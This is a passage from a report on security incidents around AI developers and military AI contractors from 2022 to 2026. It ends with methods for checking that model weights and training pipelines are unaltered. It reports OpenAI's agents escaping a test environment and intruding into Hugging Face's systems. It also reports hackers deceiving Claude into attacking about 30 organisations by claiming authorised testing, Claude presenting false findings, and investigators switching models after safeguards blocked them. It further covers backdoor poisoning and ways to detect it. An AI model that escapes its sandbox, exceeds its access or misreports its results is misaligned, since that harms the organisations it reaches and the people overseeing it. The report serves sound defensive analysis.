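An intruder at a supplier could also alter the documents that a developer intends to train on. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor in a model. The known harm from the Mercor breach comes from leaked information, not altered data. To rule out tampering, a developer would have to compare the data it received with what the specialists originally wrote.

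The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, used a master key that the company behind the tool had accidentally published in a file in May. The key gave access to the system that ran the company's internal AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. An unidentified attacker later used it to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories, and then published a version of the tool that stole credentials.

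That version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and users downloaded it roughly 49,000 times, according to Wiz. It ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models they could access with stolen Amazon credentials. Wiz said this matched a known type of crime in which thieves run AI services at the victim's expense.

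The behaviour suggests a criminal but does not prove it. The credentials could also have been useful to a spy, and someone who steals thousands of them can sell the interesting ones. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October. LiteLLM told users to assume that the malware had taken every credential on an infected machine, and to replace every password and key accessible from it.

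### Strangers using Mythos Preview

Information from the Mercor breach reportedly helped unauthorized users access a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it to only about 40 companies because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that a few people in a private chat group got access the same day.

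One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The others still had to find where the model was running, and they guessed its location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. The guess would presumably have been useless without the contractor's access, but it shows that a detail with little value of its own, such as how a company names its systems, can help someone who also has a login.

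The group could send questions to Mythos and read the answers. Nothing suggests that it obtained a copy of the model's weights, so Anthropic could in principle end the access at any time. Bloomberg's source said the members had used the model regularly but not for hacking. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, two weeks after the access began and while the group could still use the model. Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report", which suggests it had learned of the problem from journalists. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

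David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, concluded that if an online chat group could get in, China must already have done so, but he was guessing. His point that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access is stronger. A foreign intelligence service could have tried to recruit one of them or steal their login, but nobody has published evidence that any did.

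### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets from thousands of developers, found an intruder in its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset. The software that automatically processes uploaded datasets had two flaws, which allowed this one to run code on Hugging Face's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through several groups of internal machines.

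The logs recorded more than 17,000 events across many short-lived machines, and some of the activity was a decoy. Hugging Face concluded that an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company did not know which model the system used or who had started it. A reader of this first account could not have ruled out a state as the attacker.

*三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports that OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its own and had broken out of a test environment. The intrusion therefore belongs under incidents caused by an AI agent. It also shows that a patient campaign with many stages is now weaker evidence of a well-funded group of people behind an attack, because software can run one.

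The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets, and it checked its published software and found it clean. When it published its account on 16 July, it was still checking whether customers' data was affected.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The company afterwards changed its alarms so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had given the agents extra time.

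The investigators tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. They ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials recorded in the logs inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

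### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

Later that month, people from Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI itself. They were looking for flaws to report under OpenAI's bug bounty scheme, which pays outsiders for finding them. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* places Hacktron in India. Plumb (2026) writes in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that the hackers got from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours.

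The forum ran on Discourse software, which used another tool to process images. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that the tool's developers had fixed a flaw in it about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. Hacktron used the flaw to take control of the forum's server. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had struggled to write a program that did this reliably. Opus 5, which came out while the team was working, took about four hours to write one that worked against the team's own copy of the forum.

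People signed in to the help forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a mistake in OpenAI's login system meant that whoever controlled the forum could take over its users' ChatGPT accounts. One of these accounts belonged to an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex, the company's coding assistant, to the internal repository. The researchers used that account to submit one harmless change for review, to prove they could, and then stopped.

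The repository reportedly held what people familiar with it called OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", but no model weights. Accounts differ on how much of it the researchers saw. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading the source code, while 第一财经 reports that OpenAI's review found they had read a limited amount of code and information about private repositories. The two accounts can be reconciled if the researchers opened a few files only to prove that they could.

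It is also unclear how much of the operation they had permission for. 第一财经 calls all of it authorised testing, but The Hacker News reported that the forum was outside the bounty scheme. It also reported that OpenAI said its $6,500 payment recognised the flaw on its own side, "not the actions against Discourse". Deutscher dates the events to June, and the other accounts to July.

OpenAI fixed the login problem within about 14 hours of Hacktron's report. It also limited what a forum login could open and cancelled the affected tokens. As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the researchers who carried it out. A state service would not have reported it and could have kept reading the code. The researchers thought they might also have reached email and chat messages through employees' connected accounts.

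A spy would have found it harder to change OpenAI's software than to copy it. A company can require a second engineer to approve each change, which would stop an intruder who controls only one account. But this rule does not limit what the account can read. Plumb explains that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company that keeps all its code in one repository cannot limit someone's access to the part they need. Splitting the code into several repositories would make theft harder but would also slow everyday engineering.

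Three people managed this with help from AI models that state hackers also use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they found and fixed some serious problems. This suggests that a capable intruder had other routes besides Hacktron's.

### Has a state stolen a leading model's weights?

No government, court or leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading company's model. Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. No state is known to have been involved in either case.

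An insider committed the best-proven theft of AI secrets for China's benefit. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models. To convict him of espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but not that the government had asked him to do it.

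The public would learn that a state had stolen a model's weights only if the developer noticed the theft, someone traced it to the state, and the developer or a government announced it. If each of these had an even chance of happening, only one theft in eight would become public. Someone who had put the chance of such a theft at 20 per cent should then lower that estimate to only about 18 per cent after hearing of none. If seven thefts in eight became public, they should lower it to 3 per cent.

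These figures are invented, but the incidents of 2023 to 2026 give some idea of which case is closer to the truth. OpenAI did not make the forum breach public for over a year. Anthropic seems to have learned from reporters about the strangers using Mythos, and OpenAI learned of Hacktron's activity from Hacktron itself. Mandiant's figures on espionage also suggest that many intruders stay in a network for longer than the victim keeps logs.

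Developers also have little duty to tell the public. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury, and the reports are confidential. Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice report serious breaches to the EU's AI Office, which does not have to publish the reports. A government that learned of a theft by spying on the thief might keep quiet to protect its source.

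However, the size of the weights makes their theft easier to notice. A criminal who stole them would probably demand a ransom or sell them, and either could expose the theft. American agencies publicly named Chinese companies when they accused them over distillation in September 2026, and might do the same over a theft they could prove. But a state that had stolen a model could run it privately for years.

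The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and published it. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one and kept it secret, though it also doesn't support the claim that such a theft must already have happened.

### The incidents compared

| Incident | Who did it | Way in | What they reached | What they are not known to have reached | How it came to light |
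|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, December 2022 | Unattributed; one person claimed to be a researcher | Malicious package with the same name as a real one | Keys and files on users' machines | PyTorch's stable version | Maintainers learned of it after five days; the person says they reported it |
| OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | Unattributed; OpenAI believed it was a private individual | Not disclosed | Staff discussions of new technology | Systems that build and store models | Press report in 2024; OpenAI's own discovery unexplained |
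| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Suspected Chinese group, SweetSpecter | Deceptive emails with attachments | Nothing known | Work inboxes, according to OpenAI | Filters and tips from other companies |
| Axios, March 2026 | Attributed by Google to a North Korea-linked group | Malicious version of a package | Workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac programs | User data; probably the certificate | OpenAI has not explained |
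| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | Criminal; two alleged TeamPCP members charged | Malicious version of a package | Mercor's information about AI developers | Developers' weights | Malware crashed an engineer's computer |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unauthorised users, one of them a contractor's employee | Contractor's access and a guess at the model's location | Use of the model | Weights; Anthropic's core systems | Press report |
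| TanStack, May 2026 | Unattributed | Malicious version of a package | Credentials in OpenAI's code repositories | User data; other code | OpenAI has not explained |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's AI agents | Malicious dataset | Internal datasets and credentials | Public models and datasets | Monitoring with a language model |
| Hacktron, July 2026 | Researchers | Flaws in a help forum and a login system | OpenAI's main code repository | Weights | The researchers reported it |
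| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unattributed; probably criminal | Exposed key that nobody had cancelled | Credentials of the tool's users | No confirmed breach of a user's organisation | Not explained; malicious version removed after two hours |

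## 2022 to 2026: Attacks on contractors that build AI for the military

The companies that lost aircraft designs in the 2000s, such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, still build many of America's main weapons and now put AI into them. The Pentagon also buys AI from newer firms. Palantir, founded in 2003, makes Maven Smart System, which combines satellite pictures, drone video and other reports to help officers identify targets. Anduril, founded in 2017, builds drones and the software that links them to sensors and weapons. Drone makers such as Shield AI write software that can fly an aircraft without satellite navigation or a radio link. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four general AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

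### How military AI differs from a commercial service

The Pentagon estimated in 2025 that its new security certification would eventually cover about 338,000 military suppliers, roughly two-thirds of them small businesses. A drone's camera, radio, chips, software and training images may come from different firms, and an intruder can start with the least protected one.

A drone that has to recognise vehicles after losing its radio link must carry its model on board, whereas a chatbot's weights stay on the developer's machines or in a cloud service. If the drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy can try to extract the weights from the wreck. Encryption makes this harder, but the enemy can take its time. With a working copy, it could test which camouflage keeps the model from recognising its vehicles.

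Armed forces also run models on isolated networks, which keep out many intruders but prevent the developer from seeing logs that might reveal tampering. Isolation also slows updates. A chatbot developer could return every user to an earlier version within hours, but an army that learned somebody had altered its drones' model would have to test a clean copy, deliver it to each base and load it onto each drone. If the army had 600 drones spread evenly across 12 bases, and loading and checking the copy took half an hour per drone, one technician at each base would need 25 hours, or just over three working days, for that last step.

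Some errors may appear only in combat, because exercises seldom reproduce an enemy's vehicles, jamming and camouflage. A model backdoor could also have a trigger that never appears in exercises, such as a marking the enemy paints on its lorries. Chatbot users complain about wrong answers, but if a drone mistakes an enemy lorry for a bus, its operators may never find out. If the model normally misses one vehicle in ten, commanders may put a few extra misses down to bad luck.

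### The two advisories of 2022

In February 2022 the FBI, the NSA and CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, reported that since at least January 2020 Russian state-sponsored hackers had been targeting defence contractors cleared to handle classified information. The hackers tried common passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited known flaws, and they concentrated on Microsoft 365, which many companies use for email and documents. They kept access to some networks for at least six months.

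In a 2021 intrusion, the hackers took hundreds of documents about a company's products, its relations with other countries and its staff. The agencies said the stolen material was unclassified but gave Russia significant insight into weapons development schedules, vehicle specifications and plans for communications networks. Some of the targeted contractors wrote software or analysed data for the military, but the advisory did not report the theft of an AI model.

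That October the same agencies described a long intrusion at an unnamed defence organisation. Several groups had probably been in its network, some of them from January 2021 to January 2022. Investigators never established how the first intruders got into the mail server. Within four hours of getting in, the intruders were searching mailboxes. They later used an administrator's account, copied contract files from shared drives and took more files with a custom program. The agencies called the intruders "advanced persistent threat" groups, a term that usually implies state backing, but named no government.

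### Campaigns against aerospace and drone firms

Google's February 2026 report on the defence industry found that China-linked groups were the most active by volume, according to *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies* (Phillips, 2026). These groups often got in through flaws in network equipment and stayed for a long time, according to Briefly's summary, *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns*. The ranking counts only activity that Google could see and link to a country.

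In Taiwan, the security firm Trend Micro investigated two campaigns from 2023 and 2024 by a group it calls Earth Ammit. The hackers compromised software and service providers in the drone supply chain, then used those suppliers' trusted position to reach military and satellite companies. Trend Micro linked the group to Chinese-speaking hackers but did not establish that a government directed it. The known purpose was espionage, but such access could also let hackers alter a drone maker's software.

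Since mid-2024, Mandiant has responded to campaigns against aerospace, aviation and defence organisations by UNC1549, a suspected Iranian group, according to *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The group often entered large companies through the accounts of smaller partners that had remote access. It also left implants that did nothing noticeable for months, so that it could return after victims thought they had removed the intruders.

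In October 2025 the security firm ESET described attacks on three European defence companies, at least two of them involved in drones, by hackers posing as recruiters. Staff received a job description along with an altered PDF reader that installed an implant. ESET attributed the campaign to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea's government, and thought the group wanted manufacturing know-how for the country's drone programme. ESET inferred this motive partly from the choice of victims and from the word "drone" in the name of one malicious file.

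Russian groups have concentrated on technology close to the battlefield, including drones. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, has been named among the groups targeting Ukraine and other countries. Russia can use a drone's technical details almost immediately to jam or avoid it, while North Korea may want designs it can build from.

### Hackers who leave the work to AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. They targeted roughly 30 organisations and stepped in at only a handful of decision points, according to *The First AI State-Sponsored Attack*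 (2026), an article by the security company Horizon3.ai. Anthropic said only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The targets it described were technology and financial companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, so the campaign was not directed at arms makers.

Claude also made mistakes that an impatient operator could have missed. Hassan notes in *AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage* that it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. Anthropic could watch the operation and close the accounts because the hackers were using its service. However, it published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check the attribution.

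Hackers who run a downloadable model themselves avoid that kind of monitoring. By September 2026, Google had found China-linked hackers running AI in cloud systems they had breached, at the victims' expense (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*).

In August and September of that year, hackers ran a campaign whose targets included defence organisations. They used Cairn, a free tool meant for testing an organisation's security. It gives a model a goal, lets it choose and carry out one action, records the result and repeats the process. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports that the hackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and got into, or took data from, 10 of them. Three of the 19 worked in defence or defence policy, and seven were in the supply chain for semiconductors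 and advanced manufacturing.

Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, linked the campaign to Chinese intelligence collection with moderate confidence. It thought one person or a small team had run the whole campaign. The hackers used the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek, neither of which refused their requests. They often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal, and some operations then ran for more than 50 hours.

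An open registration page at one defence-policy programme exposed about 500 user records, some with military email addresses. Although the campaign was aimed at collecting information, the hackers also overwrote a document that members of an industry standards body were voting on.

People still contributed. In one case, someone gave the tool network addresses and shared passwords before it started. Unit 42 found that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication, and that the hackers mostly exploited familiar flaws and weak passwords. Patching and stronger logins should still help, though small suppliers may struggle to secure every forgotten website.

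On 16 November 2026 Google reported activity against an American aerospace organisation. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that Google observed Cairn and a similar free tool, PentAGI, in activity targeting that organisation and others across Asia. Google did not attribute the aerospace case to anyone. Anyone can download Cairn, so its use does not link the case to the campaign Unit 42 reported. DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, calls the case an intrusion, but Otto's account doesn't establish what the hackers reached or took.

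The same report described what Google believed was the first attack run from start to finish by AI. The AI system monitored newly released patches, worked out which flaw each one fixed, wrote an exploit and used it. The operators apparently spoke Russian and targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not attribute the attack to a state. As recently as February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had described AI mainly as a way for hackers to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware faster.

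### ARTEX and the breaches of US agencies

ARTEX is another free tool that directs AI agents through an intrusion. A Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, released it in the summer of 2026. It has no AI model of its own but works with almost any company's. Li removed the public code in October after hackers used it in attacks, but copies still circulate. He denied responsibility for the hackers' crimes. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, about 90% of them first seen after Li removed the code. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

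American agencies have said fairly little about who uses ARTEX. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state hackers were using it against many industries, including defence and semiconductors. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. On 5 December a second FBI notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), added law enforcement to the targets. The notice uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It did not name any victims or give the number of incidents. CISA said it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies.

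Microsoft said Chinese state-backed hackers had used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their computers. The intruders then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers, according to the FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

The reports about the CIA and the FBI are based on statements from unnamed officials. In November the news site Nextgov reported that hackers believed to have used ARTEX had broken into an unclassified system that intelligence analysts use to study public information. Officials said the breach had not affected classified systems, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, but nobody had established who did it or what they stole.

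On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials were now "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China were responsible, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reports that some officials and experts also thought China-linked hackers using ARTEX had probably breached the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. The significance of the breaches was unclear.

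The Chinese Embassy rejected the allegations, according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform*. Reuters could not verify the Times report. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carries the Reuters story under a headline that refers to classified systems, which conflicts with the other accounts of the CIA breach. These breaches are best labelled suspected Chinese state hacking, because the attribution comes mainly from anonymous officials.

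The agencies are not AI contractors, but contractors have the weaknesses that ARTEX looks for. Greig reports that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals, and that its agents can work out which organisations trust each other and attack the weaker one. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that makes hacking tools, told Nextgov that ARTEX's users give up stealth and depth for speed. An attack may therefore set off a contractor's alarms, but its staff may not react in time. The FBI recommends that software automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and that people review the decision afterwards.

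### The Army's memo on NGC2

The products that contractors deliver can also have security flaws. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the US Army's planned system for sharing battlefield data and running AI tools on it. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth nearly $100 million for a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners.

On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, an Army chief technology officer, wrote in an internal memo that the prototype should be treated as "very high risk" and that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not record what users did. Applications from outside companies had not passed the Army's security checks. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting assessment.

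Breaking Defense made the memo public in October. Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" of the programme, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of the Army's process for finding and fixing such problems.

These statements are compatible with the memo, because an early prototype can have serious flaws that its makers later fix, and the worst code may have come from other suppliers. The Army published no test results that would let outsiders judge the repairs. No public evidence shows that hackers got into the prototype, but this offers limited reassurance about the period before September 2025, because a system that does not record its users' actions would leave investigators little to examine.

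### What contractors must prove

After the thefts of the 2000s and 2010s, the Pentagon largely let contractors vouch for their own security. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to change that. The requirements began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025, and the Pentagon planned to extend them in stages to nearly all contracts by November 2028.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
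|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified data, such as technical drawings | 110 | The contractor or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Sensitive unclassified data on the most important programmes | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

Most contractors at level 2 could assess themselves in the first year. The schedule then made outside assessment the norm at that level from 10 November 2026. Between assessments, a senior manager must confirm each year that the company still complies, and a false statement can lead to prosecution or a fraud claim.

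Certification should make thefts like those described in 2022 harder. But its 110 requirements come from SP 800-171, which NIST wrote to keep government information confidential. An assessor examines the network that holds the information, not the drone or model that the contractor sells. A company could pass with a backdoor in its model because nobody has to look for one. Contracts that cover only off-the-shelf products are exempt, and classified networks follow other rules.

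Congress addressed part of this gap in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for all its AI, covering threats such as model tampering and poisoned training data. It also requires a security framework for companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The framework must cover weights, source code, training methods, suppliers and staff who might be spies, and require the strongest protection for the most capable systems. The Pentagon may build it into CMMC.

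The act leaves the technical requirements to the Pentagon, and contractors need to follow the framework only once it appears in purchasing rules or in their contracts. Congress did not specify a test that a model must pass to show that nobody has altered it. Such a test would have been hard to write, because the best detectors in the TrojAI programme worked well only on some kinds of backdoor. The act also orders the Pentagon to remove models made by DeepSeek from its systems. This reduces the risk from a dishonest supplier, but not the risk that a foreign intelligence service tampers with an American supplier's models.

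### Whether a state has altered a military model

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state altering an AI model that another country's armed forces had put into service. The known intrusions at military contractors mostly involved copying information.

States have damaged other military equipment through a supplier. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers entered the network that managed modems for a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory and disabled tens of thousands of them across Europe. Ukraine's armed forces used the satellite service. The United States, Britain and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia. Users notice this kind of sabotage at once, whereas an altered AI model would be most useful to an attacker if it appeared to work.

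In July 2025 the Russian makers of 1001, a program that adapts commercial drones for use at the front, said that unidentified hackers had broken into the servers that distribute it. The makers said the hackers had displayed false messages on operators' screens but had not altered the program. Nobody has publicly attributed the intrusion to a state.

A military that discovered an altered model would have good reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement would tell the enemy that the alteration had worked and had been discovered. A military might also never discover the alteration. To investigate why a drone ignored an enemy vehicle, analysts would want the model file from that drone and the hash of the version the developer approved. If the drone was destroyed, they could check only the copies left at the base, and an intruder might have altered only the copy on that drone.

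## 2023 to 2026: Checking that a model and its pipeline are unaltered

Backdoor scanners examine a finished model for signs of tampering. A developer that keeps good records can also check more directly whether a model file is the one its staff approved, whether they built it from the intended data and code, and whether it is the model now answering users. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

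A hypothetical chatbot has 300 billion weights, which fill 600 gigabytes in 120 files. A few smaller files hold its settings. The developer trained it in 1,000 stretches and saved a copy of the weights after each one.

### Is this the approved file?

When training ends, software computes a hash for each file and writes the names and hashes into one list. This takes about five minutes at two gigabytes a second. An engineer then signs the list. Before a serving machine loads the model, it checks the signature, computes the hashes again and does not start if any file is altered, missing or extra.

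Signing one list is safer than signing each file separately, because an intruder could replace a separately signed file with the same file from an older version, whose signature would also be valid. The list has to cover the settings files too, because some settings change how the model behaves. An intruder could still replace the whole model with an older release and its signed list, so the machine also has to check that it is running the right version.

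In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in this way. Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer helped develop it. A developer can sign with its own key, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore, the free signing service with a public log. Nvidia signs models it publishes in its online catalogue.

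Sigstore limits the harm from stolen keys by issuing certificates that last about ten minutes. In November 2026 researchers at the software company Chainguard found a flaw that defeated this limit. To check one common type of signature, a computer multiplies a number derived from the file by the signer's public key. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero, so the multiplication gave the same result for every file, and one fixed signature was valid for all of them. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, someone who stole one login token could have kept signing new files indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the day Chainguard reported the flaw.

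A signature protects users only if they check it. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested 25 of the programs that developers use to download packages, to see whether they would notice if a compromised repository added malicious code. Fewer than half checked downloads against a saved list of hashes by default, and only two verified every package.

A model's file format also affects its security. Many older models use Python's "pickle" format, which can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, holds only numbers and a short index of how to arrange them. This keeps out malicious programs, but the model's weights can still contain a backdoor.

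The developer can also keep a reference copy of the model where ordinary staff accounts cannot change it, such as on write-once storage. If a serving machine's files fail the hash check, investigators can compare them with the copy to see which weights changed, which may help them work out what the intruder wanted. The developer can also use the copy to restore the model. But the copy is another complete set of weights that someone could steal, so it needs as much protection from reading as from alteration.

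Many developers compress a model before serving it, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed files have different hashes, so the original signed list cannot be used to verify them. The developer has to compress the model on a trusted machine and sign the new files. A second machine can repeat the compression to check that it produces the same files.

These measures don't help if an intruder altered the weights before the engineer signed them, or if the intruder controls the signing machine. The developer can reduce the second risk by requiring two people to compute the hashes on separate machines and both sign. The intruder would then have to take over both machines or alter the weights before either person receives them.

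### Was it made from the stated data and code?

To catch earlier tampering, the developer has to sign records earlier in the pipeline. In-toto, an open standard first published in 2019, provides a format in which each step produces a signed record with the hashes of its input and output files. Suppose the record for cleaning the chatbot's data gives an output hash beginning 7c1, while the record for training gives an input hash beginning e40. Either record would look normal by itself, but together they show that somebody changed the data between the two steps.

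A single hash can represent a dataset of a billion documents. Software hashes every document, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. To confirm that a particular document belongs to the dataset, a checker needs only about 30 other hashes, one from each round of pairing, because each round halves the number of hashes.

Hashes can also protect datasets that consist only of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that such pictures could change after the dataset's creators had looked at them. They estimated that somebody could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01 per cent of the pictures in either of two large datasets. If the creators publish a hash for each picture, users can discard the pictures that no longer match, although this will also remove some harmless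 pictures that a website has resized. A picture that was already malicious when the creators computed its hash will still pass.

A component list, often called a bill of materials, names the packages, datasets and earlier models that went into a product, with their versions. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024. After attacks like those on Axios and LiteLLM, a developer with complete lists can quickly find which machines and training runs used the malicious version. The lists do not show whether a component is sound, and they do not help with unrecorded components.

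In December 2024, unidentified attackers released malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition. Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the first malicious versions came out of the project's own release system and had valid provenance records. The attackers uploaded later versions with a stolen token, and these had no records. Investigators could therefore tell the batches apart, but a user who accepted every package with a valid record would have installed the first batch.

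Records for packages are now fairly common. Since July 2025, npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, has produced them by default for projects that use its short-lived logins. PyPI, where AI developers get most of their Python packages, has supported signed records since 2024. Nesbitt notes that these records generally show who published a file but not which source code it came from. SLSA's rules for build systems call for the source code to be identified too.

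### Rerunning parts of the training

A provenance record is only a statement by whoever controlled the training machines. The developer can test it by repeating the training, but repeating all of it would double the cost. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed repeating only selected parts, and in 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to check whether companies or countries keep to agreed limits on AI training.

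Developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during training, so that they can resume if a machine fails. For the invented chatbot, 1,000 checkpoints would fill 600 terabytes, and several times more with the other numbers needed to resume training. The developer signs the hash of each checkpoint and records the code, the documents in the order the model saw them, and the starting values for any random choices. A checker picks some stretches of training between checkpoints at random. For each stretch, the checker loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded documents and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. The checker must choose the stretches after the developer has signed the records, because an intruder who knew the choice in advance could tamper only with the other stretches.

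The developer can easily catch an intruder who edits a stored checkpoint, because the weights at the start of each stretch of training should have the same hash as the weights at the end of the previous one. Comparing all of these hashes takes little compute. To detect tampering within a stretch, the developer has to rerun that stretch.

If an intruder altered one of the 1,000 stretches of a training run, rerunning 50 chosen at random has a 5 per cent chance of including it. This uses 5 per cent of the computing power of the original training, or about $5 million for a $100 million run. A 95 per cent chance would require rerunning 950 stretches. If the intruder altered 10 stretches, 50 reruns have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the chance rises to 93 per cent if the intruder altered 50.

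Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. If an intruder added 250 unrecorded documents to the chatbot's training at random points, they would fall in about 220 of the 1,000 stretches, and 50 reruns would almost certainly include some of those. The checker might still miss the documents, because each one changes the weights very little. If the documents had been in the dataset from the start, the record would list them and the rerun would reproduce the backdoor.

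Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test in 2023 that needs less computation. A model briefly does slightly better on documents it has just been trained on, so a checker can measure whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the documents that the training record lists just before it. The test can expose a record that lists the wrong data, but it can't reveal a few documents left out of the record, because the checker doesn't know to test them.

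### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 0.8 to 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

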